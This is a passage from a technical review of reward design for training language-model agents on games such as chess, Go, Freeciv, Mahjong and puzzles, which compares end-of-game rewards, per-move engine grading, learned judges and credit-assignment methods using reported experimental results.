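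Ma and colleagues then simplified the reward to see which parts mattered. Rewarding only the top move lowered performance, as did rewarding the top three moves equally. The tiers without the deductions did almost as well as the full formula, so most of the benefit came from coarse grading rather than the exact win rates.

*ChessArena* reports the one clear failure of a graded reward. Liu, He and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on chess text and on other models' good moves, then trained it further with GRPO. Their final reward added 0.1 for a correct format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. They also tried a continuous reward based on the move's rank among all legal moves.

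| Version | Chose a top-three move | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 14.8% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning only | 23.4% | 96.9% |
| Then the continuous rank reward | 12.7% | 90.3% |
| Then the final reward | 40.2% | 92.9% |

The run with the continuous reward used 10,000 positions, and the final run used 56,000. Less training could explain a smaller gain, but it is unlikely to explain why performance fell below the starting point. Liu, He and colleagues suggest that only the few best moves are worth learning, and that ranking all moves can lead the model to choose merely decent ones.

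Another of their measurements doesn't fit that explanation. It compares the win rate after the model's move with the average over all legal moves, and counts an illegal move as −100%. The model trained with the continuous reward scored −9.8%, nearly all of it because 9.7% of its moves were illegal. Its legal moves were therefore about as good as random legal moves, and a model that had learned to settle for decent moves would have done better. The run seems to have destroyed what the model learned in fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't establish why. Models did learn from rank rewards in the experiments of Hwang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, so the problem was probably specific to this run.

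Rewarding only a top move failed in *ChessArena* too. The model soon stopped varying its answers, and training collapsed. The type of position may matter. A puzzle has one move that stands out, so rewarding only that move loses little information. But an ordinary position often has several moves of nearly equal value, and requiring an exact match then penalizes the model for playing a good one. Rewarding any of the top three moves reduces this problem.

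### Practice positions and whole games

In a game, the agent's own moves determine which positions it meets next, whereas in single-move training the designer sets the positions by choosing the collection $D$. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by training one set of models on the fixed collection of 100,000 positions and another on positions from games against Stockfish's weakest setting. Stockfish graded the moves in the same way for both sets.

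The fixed collection gave better results on puzzles, and the positions from play did better in complete games. The measure for games was average centipawn loss, the average drop in the engine's evaluation with each of the agent's moves. This is a sensible measure of move quality, but it comes from Stockfish, the same engine that supplied the reward. The results therefore show that the agent had learned to follow Stockfish's judgement in games as well as in puzzles, but not how many more games it would win.

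In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on engine-generated moves and lines of play, then used the engine's ranking of single moves as the reward. The trained model beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, on several single-position tests, but it played complete games poorly against OpenAI's o3. The training positions came mostly from the middle and end of games, and the team suspects that this weakened the model's openings.

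Liu, He and colleagues balanced their training positions across openings, middlegames and endgames. Their model's rating in complete games against other language models rose from 1612 after fine-tuning to 1776 after reinforcement learning. The 1776 rating comes from only 16 games and has a margin of error of about 180 points either way, so the model probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

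### Is missing knowledge the limit?

Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of chess knowledge in the models. The models failed to track the board, as described earlier, and learned nothing useful when the team removed the list of legal moves from the prompt. The team also tried first fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 worked solutions by o3, but both then reached about the same plateau or a lower one.

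LoGos supports this explanation. Its smaller version is built on Qwen2.5-7B, as is one of the Chess-R1 models. Before any reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned this version on 10 million KataGo-annotated Go positions, mixed with reasoning examples from mathematics and programming. It then reached 88.1% on their Go test, and a 32-billion-parameter version reached 88.6%.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 25% to 30% in Chess-R1, because the Go test accepts any of KataGo's listed candidate moves, and there can be ten of them. A program that imitates beginners scores 67.4% on the test, and one that imitates top amateurs and professionals scores 87.8%, so LoGos had reached that top level by this measure. Ma and colleagues also applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to models without the Go fine-tuning, including two already trained on long reasoning, and none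 scored as high as the program that imitates beginners.

The opposite test keeps the crude reward but gives the model chess knowledge first. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model called C1 in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. Stockfish solved about 40,000 puzzles, and another language model wrote explanations that worked toward each solution as if it were not already known. After fine-tuning C1 on these explanations, they rewarded it only for matching the best move, as in the sparse version of Chess-R1, and this time the model improved.

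| Model and test | Before game training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGos, 7 billion: one of KataGo's candidate moves | 1.4% | 60–70% | 88.1% |
| C1, 4 billion: first move of a chess puzzle | near 0 | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| *ChessArena* model, 8 billion: a top-three chess move | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |

C1's 48.1% is for the first move only, on a different set of puzzles, so it can't be compared directly with Chess-R1's results either. But two of the Chess-R1 models learned nothing from the sparse reward, while C1 improved from 40.9% to 48.1% with it. Such a reward can evidently keep a weak model from starting to learn, but it is good enough for progress once the model gets some positions right. The plateau also isn't a limit on language models in general. In the same test, GPT-5, by now an old model, found the first move 76.7% of the time.

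Results differ on whether fine-tuning on the best moves alone prepares a model well for reinforcement learning. When Ma and colleagues left out the candidate lines and win rates, their 7-billion-parameter model stayed below 50% even after reinforcement learning. In chess, Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that training on best moves alone was among their most effective preparations, but during reinforcement learning the model's written reasoning often stopped matching the move it chose. Training on whole lines of play gave about equal strength and kept the reasoning consistent with the move.

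LoGos shows a milder form of this. Strong amateur players checked 226 of its answers and judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 121 of those came with a correct explanation. The engine grades only the move, so the reward does not correct a wrong explanation that ends in a good move.

Small models trained from scratch allow a more controlled test. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The better a model predicted human moves before reinforcement learning, the more puzzles it solved afterward. When total compute was small, extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weaker starting model, but it became more useful as compute grew. For a 20-million-parameter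 model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

Hwang and colleagues take the stronger view that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model can already do. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), another chess experiment, is consistent with this. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 38% to as much as 61%, while agreement with Stockfish's top move stayed at 9% to 10%. But Shen and colleagues found mixed effects on individual moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

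## Which reward does better over whole games?

Grading single moves can't show which reward produces the better player, because the agent never has to play on from positions its own earlier decisions created. Few teams have trained the same language model on whole games with both kinds of reward. In the most detailed comparison, Liu and colleagues tested three rewards in Freeciv: the final score, the visible score after every turn, and their judge's estimate after every turn.

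### Three rewards in Freeciv

The agent was Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, with its written reasoning switched off. Training had four phases, each starting earlier in the game than the last. In the first, the agent took over saved games at turn 100, with 20 turns left. The other phases started at turns 80, 40 and 1, with 40, 80 and 120 turns left. For each reward, every phase after the first continued training the model from the previous phase.

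Each phase had 12 iterations of 64 games (eight from each of eight starting positions), so every reward got 768 games per phase. Only the advantage calculation differed between rewards. Liu and colleagues ran the whole sequence with three random seeds.

This equal budget doesn't count the games needed to build the judge. Bots played at least 2,900 of the judge's training positions to the end eight times each, or about 23,000 continuations. Bots cost far less to run than a language model, but a trainer has to run these games before the agent learns anything.

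The next table gives the average gain in final score over each phase, with the lowest and highest of the three seeds in brackets. The test positions came from 45 games that the agents never trained on. Each agent played eight games from each position before and after the phase, and a game counted as zero if rivals destroyed the agent's civilization.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | 120 turns left |
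|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-game | 0.53 (−0.4 to 1.1) | 7.11 (7.0 to 7.2) | 5.04 (3.0 to 7.4) | 2.87 (−0.3 to 4.6) |
| Visible score | 2.72 (1.4 to 3.5) | 3.68 (1.9 to 7.0) | 0.83 (−0.1 to 1.4) | 4.87 (2.5 to 6.3) |
| Judge | 0.62 (−0.3 to 1.9) | 3.61 (−0.4 to 7.4) | 8.94 (5.4 to 11.6) | 2.77 (0.6 to 5.1) |

No reward did best at every stage. The visible score helped most with 20 turns left, when it is already close to the final score. The end-of-game reward did best with 40 turns left, with similar results across its three seeds. With 80 turns left, the judge gained 77% more than the end-of-game reward and over ten times as much as the visible score. This is the middle of the game, where scoreboard traps are common and the judge can already rank positions fairly well.

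The judge's lead over the visible score in that phase is about 8 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 across seeds. Its lead over the end-of-game reward is less certain. It averaged 3.9 points across the three seeds (0.7, 6.9 and 4.2), with a standard error of about 1.8.

### A large gain from a weak start

Gains measure improvement, and the agents did not start the 80-turn phase equally strong. In the first seed, the judge and the end-of-game reward had produced similar gains with 40 turns left (7.4 and 7.2 points), and the judge then led by only 0.7 points in the 80-turn phase. The judge pulled ahead in the other two seeds, where its agents had gained 3.1 and 7.5 points less than the end-of-game agents with 40 turns left. The two phases together give 12.55 points for the judge and 12.15 for the end-of-game reward, but these totals are only a rough guide because the phases use different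 test positions.

The third seed is the clearest case. The judge's agent gained 11.6 points, the largest gain in the table, but it finished the phase at 52.4, the lowest score of any single-reward agent at that stage. The best reached 60.2. The judge's agent must have started the phase at about 40.8, almost the same as the untrained model's 40.7, because it had learned almost nothing in the first two phases.

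Weak agents catch up only under some rewards, though. In two of the seeds, the visible-score agents had also learned little with 40 turns left, and they gained only 1.4 and 1.1 points in the next phase. Agents evidently learned something from the judge in the middle of the game that they did not learn from the visible score. To find out whether they also learn more from the judge than from the final score, a trainer would have to start training under each reward from the same model.

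### Scores over the full game

In the last phase, the agent plays all 120 turns. Here Liu and colleagues also tried the mixed rewards described earlier, which begin each game with a simpler reward and shift to the judge around turn 35. They tried the reverse order too, and a three-part schedule that returns to the final score at turn 80.

| Reward in the last phase | Model it started from | Gain | Final score | Civilization destroyed |
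|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-game | its own | 2.87 | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Visible score | its own | 4.87 | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Judge | judge's | 2.77 | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Visible score, then judge | judge's | 5.21 | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| End-of-game, then judge | judge's | 5.15 | 23.35 | 4.0% |
| Judge, then end-of-game | judge's | 1.76 | | |
| Visible score, judge, then end-of-game | judge's | 2.84 | | |

Training on the judge's reward alone produced the weakest final agent, despite a large gain in the 80-turn phase. Agents trained on three of the other rewards scored within 0.14 points of each other, too close to rank. Training at all mattered much more than the choice of reward. The untrained model scored 7.38, and the best of five agents that relied on prompting instead of training scored 13.23.

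Subtracting each gain from the final score gives a rough estimate of how well the agents played full games before the last phase, provided that both columns average the same seeds. By this estimate, the end-of-game agents started at about 20.3 points, the visible-score agents at 18.4 and the judge's agents at 18.5. The visible-score agents and the judge's agents were thus about equally good at full games, even though the judge's agents had just gained 8.9 points in games from turn 40 and the visible-score agents only 0.8.

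The opening probably accounts for much of this. The single-reward agents scored between 52 and 60 points at the end of the 80-turn phase when they started from turn 40, but no reward produced an average above 24 from turn 1. An agent that takes over at turn 40 inherits a much better civilization than it can build itself, and learning to run a healthy civilization is of limited use if the agent never gets one. The judge also helps least in the first 40 turns, because its ranking of the agents' positions in turns 10 to 29 is hardly better than random.

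Rivals also destroyed the judge-trained agent's civilization more than twice as often as the end-of-game agent's. If the final scores also count these games as zero, the surviving games averaged about 23.6 points for the judge-trained agent and 24.2 for the end-of-game agent, and lost civilizations explain about two-thirds of the gap in overall average score. Poor guidance in the opening, when there are few cities to lose, is a plausible cause of the extra losses, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

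### What the mixed rewards add

The fairest comparison in the last phase is between the judge alone and the two mixed rewards that switch to it, since all three started from the same models. Both mixed rewards gained more than the judge alone in every seed, by 2.4 points on average. Replacing the judge's early estimates with almost any more reliable signal seems to help.

It is much less clear whether mixing beats the simpler rewards. The agents that shifted from the visible score to the judge gained slightly more than those that used the visible score throughout (5.21 points against 4.87), but they gained more in only two of the three seeds and finished with a lower score. The two groups also started from different models. The starting scores are uncertain by about a point, since the subtraction above gives 18.5, 17.2 and 18.2 for the judge alone and the two mixed rewards, which all began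 from the same models.

The reversed order, which starts with the judge and shifts to the final score, did worst, although it ran in only two seeds. In those seeds it gained 1.76 points on average, compared with 6.2 for the opposite order. One would expect this from a judge that ranks openings badly. When Liu and colleagues tested the trained agents from turn 40, the order made little difference. In the two seeds that all four schedules share, average scores ranged from 56.6 to 59.3, with the three-part schedule highest. The choice of schedule therefore seems to have mainly affected how the agents played the opening.

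This also weakens the paper's recommendation that the judge should keep its weight to the end once it has taken over. The three-part schedule gained less over the full game than the two schedules that end with the judge, but in those two seeds its agents played the last 80 turns at least as well on average. Any harm from returning to the final score at turn 80 should have appeared in those turns.

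Liu and colleagues also tested whether the judge helps because it gives credit after every turn. They kept the end-of-game method but replaced the real final score with the judge's estimate for the final position. The next table gives the change in training score per iteration with 40 turns left, averaged over two seeds.

| Reward | Change per iteration |
|---|---|
| Real final score | +0.97 |
| Visible score after every turn | +0.50 |
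| Judge after every turn | +0.44 |
| Judge on the final position only | −0.13 |

The judge was useless when it scored only the last position. But the real final score, also given only once, did better than either per-turn reward, so late timing can't be the whole problem. The comparison mainly shows that an estimate is a poor substitute for a score that is already known. Two other differences make the comparison less clear. The last agent in the table began from the untrained model, while the others had already trained with 20 turns left. It also used a fixed set of reference positions, which caps the judge's estimate.

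### A precedent in Mahjong

Rewarding an agent with changes in a predicted result is older than language-model agents. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to play Japanese Mahjong, a four-player tile game. On the site used, a game lasts 8 to 12 rounds. Each round produces a score, but the end-of-game reward depends only on the players' ranking by total score.

They rejected the two obvious rewards, the final reward and the round score. The final reward is the same for every round, however well the agent played it. The round score can mislead, as Freeciv's visible score does, because a player with a big lead may sensibly let a trailing opponent win the last round instead of taking risks.

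They therefore trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the final reward from the rounds played so far. Its training data were the game logs of top human players. The reward for round $k$ was the change in the prediction,

$$\Phi(x_k) - \Phi(x_{k-1}),$$

where $x_k$ stands for everything the predictor has seen by the end of that round. This has the same form as a change in win estimate, except that it arrives once per round and a round contains many decisions.

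After 1.5 million training games each, the agent with the predictor had a better long-term rank than the agent trained on round scores. The test covered a million games against weaker opponents, so luck in the deal is unlikely to explain the difference. The two agents also played differently in the way the theory predicts. Li and colleagues describe a last round in which the agent has a large lead and a good hand. The agent trained on round scores made a risky discard to win the round, while the agent with the predictor played safe and kept first place.

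Both rewards in this experiment arrive before the end of the game, and none of the agents learned from the final reward alone. The experiment therefore supports using a forecast of the result over an intermediate score, but it doesn't support per-turn rewards in general. Suphx later reached a long-term rank of 8.74 dan on the site, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players. That version had more training, including temporary access to the hidden tiles, so its rank doesn't measure what the predictor contributed.

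The predictor also didn't separate skill from luck. Its inputs included scores and similar facts about each round but not the quality of the starting tiles, so an easy win from a lucky deal got the same reward as a hard one. Li and colleagues list this as something to improve. Such luck largely averages out over 1.5 million games, but it would be a bigger problem for a language model trained on a few thousand.

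### Puzzles with a solver

The strongest result for per-turn credit comes from games in which the evaluator, a solver, is almost always right. In CAST, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They started from DAPO's version of GRPO, which uses only the win or loss, and added the solver's score for each turn. The boards were small: 6 × 6 squares with two boxes in Sokoban, seven mines in Minesweeper, and seven vehicles in Rush Hour, where the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. The table shows the percentage of 200 new boards solved, averaged over four attempts per board and three training runs. The harder boards had more boxes, mines or vehicles than any in training.

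| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Rush Hour | Average | Average on harder boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.9 |
| GRPO, result only | 71.3 | 9.7 | 53.8 | 44.9 | 19.2 |
| DAPO, result only | 71.9 | 29.8 | 32.5 | 44.7 | 18.7 |
| CAST, result and solver | 77.0 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 28.4 |

Adding the solver raised the average from 44.7% to 62.1%. CAST also reached DAPO's best level 1.7 to 2.0 times faster, in 120, 200 and 140 training steps on the three games, compared with 200, 400 and 240 for DAPO.

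The 17-point rise somewhat overstates the solver's contribution. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from Rush Hour, where DAPO did much worse than plain GRPO. DAPO's performance there had peaked by step 240 and then dropped, but the table uses the model from step 300. The better result-only method for each game gives an average of about 52%, roughly 10 points below CAST, which still leads in all three games.

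The results across games partly fit the problem of uniform groups from the first section. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight rollouts. If all boards were equally hard, the untrained model would lose every game in about 1% of Sokoban groups, 69% of Minesweeper groups and 92% of Rush Hour groups. Even in those groups, the solver can still identify which moves made progress. CAST's lead over the better result-only method was smallest in Sokoban (5 points), where all-loss groups would be rare, but it was larger in Minesweeper (15 points) than in Rush Hour (11 points), where they would be most common.

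Some of the improvement carried over to tasks without a solver. Without further training, the CAST agents completed 37.9% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and 22.7% of the shopping tasks in WebShop. The DAPO agents completed 30.4% and 16.6%, and the untrained model 30.2% and 18.8%. Better credit assignment during training seems to have taught the CAST agents habits that are useful elsewhere, such as checking requirements before an irreversible step.

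Exact solvers exist for few games, so Wang and colleagues also replaced the Rush Hour solver with a learned value network. They trained a small deep Q-network on 8,000 puzzles, with a reward for solving the puzzle and a small penalty for each move, and never gave it the solver's distances. Two further rounds of training made its estimates agree with its own estimates one move later. The second round also lowered the estimate slightly for every occupied square between the car and the exit. With this network as the evaluator, the language model finished only slightly below its result with the exact solver and above all the methods that had no solver.

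This is encouraging for games without solvers, but the test was easy for a learned evaluator. The network practised for 3 million steps in a game with no randomness, on boards of the same size and difficulty as those the language model trained on. All three games are single-player puzzles, so the evaluator never has to predict an opponent's reply, and only Minesweeper has hidden information. Even in Minesweeper, the program that counts the remaining moves plays on the actual board, so it can check whether its guesses would have hit a mine. By contrast, Freeciv's judge had to predict the outcome of a four-player game many turns ahead from a partial view of the map.

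Solver queries also added very little time, taking less than 0.01% of total training time, while language generation took 99.9% of the time needed to play a game.

Rewards based on a strong solver don't always produce strong play. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to imitate about 5,000 expert poker decisions with written explanations. They then rewarded each of its decisions using regrets from a solver, which measure how much better the alternatives would have done. The model's explanations came to resemble an expert's, but its play remained uncompetitive. Poker hands are short, so a long delay before the result can't be the main obstacle. The team had more success letting the model consult the solver during play.

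### More frequent rewards can do worse

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) varied how often a model received rewards in text adventures, without using an evaluator. They used TextWorld, which generates quests in which the player types commands to explore rooms and handle objects, and which can also reward intermediate steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 games with each of three reward frequencies and tested it on 100 new games. They trained with two methods: PPO, with a critic for individual tokens, and RLOO, which has no critic and compares each rollout with the average of the others. The untrained model won 29% of its games.

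| Steps per reward | Games won, PPO | Games won, RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (end of game only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent reward did better than the end-of-game reward with both methods. The intermediate reward helped RLOO just as much, but with PPO it left the model no better than before training. That failure may be due to chance. With 100 test games, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 12-point drop is not conclusive, and results can vary between training runs by more than the test error. But the results rule out a simple rule that more frequent rewards always help. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that the reward frequency has to suit the training method.

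They got a larger effect in software repair by grading the result itself more finely. Rewarding the agent only for passing every test left its success rate at 4.2%, barely above the untrained model's 4%. Rewarding it for the share of tests passed raised the rate to 22%. When language models wrote the tests in place of the real ones, the agent reached only 7.2% or 9.3%. These rates come from just 25 test tasks, but they suggest that an agent can learn a good deal from an accurate, graded result without any estimate of what comes next. Freeciv's final score is also more finely graded than a win or loss, because two lost games rarely end with the same score. That may be why the end-of-game reward did so well there, and it could do worse in chess or Gomoku, where every loss earns the same reward.

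## How far can end-of-game rewards go on their own?

The final result always identifies the winner correctly and needs no evaluator. It also reflects the agent's own play, so it doesn't depend on an assumption about who plays the rest of the game. End-of-game rewards have done well in comparisons so far. Freeciv agents trained on the final score matched the best of the alternatives, and DouZero, which used the result as the target for every move, topped a public ranking. The main drawback is that training takes many games.

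### Strong play and how much it cost

DeepNash, a program that DeepMind presented in 2022, learned the board game Stratego by playing against itself. The game rewarded it only for the final result, and games can last hundreds of moves. It reached expert human level after billions of games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was also rewarded mainly for the final result, but it began by imitating human games and got extra rewards for following human strategies. In an early version, each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft II.

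OpenAI compared rewarding the final result with using a hand-made reward in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes and a program makes some 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions. It received 5 points for a win and smaller amounts for gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings, with penalties for dying. The team modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee doesn't apply because, for example, the agent keeps its reward for gold after losing the gold.

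OpenAI (2018) trained an earlier one-against-one version with only the reward for winning or losing. Training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while midway. The agent still reached a semi-professional level, scoring 70 on TrueSkill, a rating based on match results. The best agent with the hand-made reward reached 90. Berner and colleagues later ran a small version of the same test with full teams. The agent consistently beat a scripted opponent, though it needed far more games than with the hand-made reward. It fought well late in the game but played the beginning poorly, as expected if credit from the result is weakest there.

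Trainers of language models can't tolerate a tenfold slowdown as OpenAI could. In June 2018, OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of Dota a day, or about two million games of normal length, while Wang's Gomoku system played 1,046 games in total.

All three programs also learned a value function from their games, and in OpenAI Five this critic did most of the credit assignment. OpenAI Five used generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$, applied 7.5 times a second, so the real result had a weight of only 0.6% for a decision made 100 steps (13 seconds) before the end. Machines also sent off training data every 34 seconds, long before most games had finished. If the win/loss experiments used the same settings, the result could affect training on the first 40 minutes of a game only through the critic's estimates. Training without the outside evaluator still relied on bootstrapping, but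 the estimates were learned from results alone and continually corrected by them.

### Language models that play themselves

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the self-play method from the first section, which rewards only the final result. The training games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple trading game. The table gives win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

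| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Trading game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% |
| Base model, untrained | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| After self-play on all three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% |

The model clearly learned a great deal from end-of-game rewards alone. But before training, it played worse than random in two of the games, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give valid moves. After training, it played at about the level of an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

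Self-play also keeps the results informative, because the agent has both wins and losses to compare. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it still won no games after 16 updates. In self-play, it won 50% to 53% of its games against its own recent versions throughout training.

The separate running average for each seat was essential. Without it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. One model plays both seats for opposite rewards, and if one seat wins more often, rewards that aren't corrected for this add noise to every update.

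Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, extended this approach with an advantage for each turn. If $r_j$ is the reward after turn $j$ and $p$ is the player's seat, the advantage of turn $k$ is

$$\hat{A}^{p}_k = R^{p}_k - \text{mean}(R^{p}), \qquad R^{p}_k = \sum_{j \ge k} r^{p}_j.$$

The mean covers all turns played from the same seat, which is the paper's per-agent normalisation. Suppose a player's rewards over six turns are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The sums from each turn onwards are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, so no turn gets credit for rewards received before it.

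This distinguishes between turns only if the game gives rewards before it ends. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players score a point for each card they play correctly. In tic-tac-toe, the only game reward comes at the end, so every turn of a won game gets the same credit for winning, though small rewards for format and length vary by turn. The next table compares the method with SPIRAL's, which gives each game a single advantage. Both were trained on the same three games. Scores range from 0, the worst performance observed, to 100, the best possible.

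| Game | Advantage per turn | Advantage per game |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.1 | 48.4 |
| Kuhn poker | 40.1 | 42.1 |
| Mini Hanabi | 54.3 | 24.9 |
| Connect Four (not in training) | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| Leduc Hold'em (not in training) | 54.6 | 6.1 |
| Simple Hanabi (not in training) | 36.8 | 5.5 |

Among the training games, only Mini Hanabi shows a large gap, and it is also the only one that awards points during play. Those points count toward the actual score, so the agent gets earlier feedback without relying on an estimate that could be wrong. The gap in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, needs another explanation.

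These projects provide little evidence about long games. A tic-tac-toe player makes at most five moves. A Connect Four player can make up to 21, but the agents never trained on that game.

### More wins without better moves

An agent can win more often without choosing better moves at every turn. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO, with rewards based only on success or failure. The tasks included FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player has to cross ice without falling into a hole, and programming over several turns. They then gave the trained and untrained models the same intermediate positions and graded their moves by exact value under perfect play in FrozenLake and by the share of tests passed in programming.

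| Measure | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model moves better, all positions | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model moves better, after an inserted mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after a mistake, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after a mistake, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model had mainly learned to recover from errors. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, its advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared. In FrozenLake, the measure of move quality may exaggerate the decline. It uses perfect-play values, which are calculated as if every later move will be perfect, and an agent that recovers well may be right to choose a different move. This flaw in the measure doesn't explain the programming result, where the quality of single steps fell during training while overall success rose.

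Recovering from mistakes is a useful skill in forgiving games such as chess and Gomoku, but it helps less in Sokoban. Rewarding each FrozenLake move by its exact value kept performance steadier when turns were scarce, and so did GiGPO, which uses only end-of-game results.

### Comparing games that reach the same position

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO. Like GRPO, GiGPO samples a group of rollouts. It then finds positions that occur more than once. For each of these, it compares the discounted returns that followed each action and adds this comparison to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

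Suppose an agent in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, sees the same search page three times across two rollouts. In the first rollout, it opens the wrong item, returns to the page, opens the right item and completes the purchase one turn later. In the second, it moves to the next page of results and fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, opening the right item earns 0.95, opening the wrong one earns 0.86 and moving to the next page earns 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.60 gives credits of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. These credits rank the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

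With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks from 72.8% to about 86%, and on WebShop from 56.8% to 65–67%. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training step.

The method depends on positions repeating, which they do when an agent wanders between rooms or web pages. Even in ALFWorld, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% to 36% of steps had no match and so got no credit of their own. In Gomoku, every move adds a stone, so a position can't recur within a game. Two games from the same opening usually match only until they diverge. If each move has a 50% chance of being the same in both games, about one pair in 1,000 still matches after ten moves.

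The results are also noisy even when rollouts reach the same position. Suppose all eight rollouts reach the position from the first section, and six play the sound move while two play the weak one. The difference between the two win rates then has a standard error of about 0.40, four times the true gap of 0.10.

Fang and colleagues compare similar positions as well as identical ones, giving more weight to those whose text descriptions share more words. This raised the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 85.2% to 90.6%. The method would be risky in board games, because moving one stone barely changes the description of a Gomoku position but can turn a win into a loss.

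### Replaying from saved positions

If positions don't repeat by chance, a trainer can save one and play the game out several times after each candidate move. The average result for each move is an unbiased estimate of its value for this agent against this opponent. Board games are easy to save and restore, so the obstacle is the computation required, which Feng, Xue and colleagues call prohibitive for language-model agents.

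In a 40-turn game, a continuation from a typical turn lasts about 20 more turns. Assigning credit in one game by playing eight continuations from every turn would take about 6,400 extra turns, or about two days at 28 seconds a turn. Eight is still far below the 200 games per move needed to detect a 10-percentage-point drop in the chance of winning. The trainer could replay only a few important turns, but would need a way to find them. Bots that need little compute could play the continuations instead, as Liu and colleagues did for their Freeciv judge, but the results would then measure the bots' chances of winning rather than the agent's.

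### Predicting the result from unfinished games

*RUDDER*, first published in 2018, trains a second network to predict the final return from the game so far. As in Suphx, the reward is the change in that prediction, but RUDDER gives it after every turn and trains the predictor on the agent's own games. These changes add up to approximately the real return, so RUDDER redistributes the final reward over the game. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that, ideally, each reward arrives so promptly that the expected future reward is zero.

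The predictor takes little compute compared with a language model, but it needs games with varied results. The reimplementation in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) starts training it only after storing more than 256 games with at least two different returns, so training never starts if the agent always loses. In long games, the predictor may also assign credit to the wrong turn. If it detects a blunder only when the opponent punishes it five turns later, the penalty falls on the later turn.

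*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial language model instead of training a predictor. Its agents search for answers to questions whose correct answers the trainer knows. After each search step, the frozen model computes the probability of the correct answer given the transcript so far. If $d_k$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the answer after step $k$, plus a small constant, the next step's basic credit is $\log(d_k/d_{k+1})$. Reducing $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. *TRACE* averages this credit over the next few steps and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. On a search test with a fixed set of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.2% to 35.6%.

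*TRACE* needs only one extra pass of the frozen model over each transcript, but a game has no correct answer for that model to predict. A trainer could instead have it estimate the probability that the agent wins. The frozen model would then be an ordinary language-model evaluator, with the weaknesses that such models show in chess and Freeciv.

### Starting near the end

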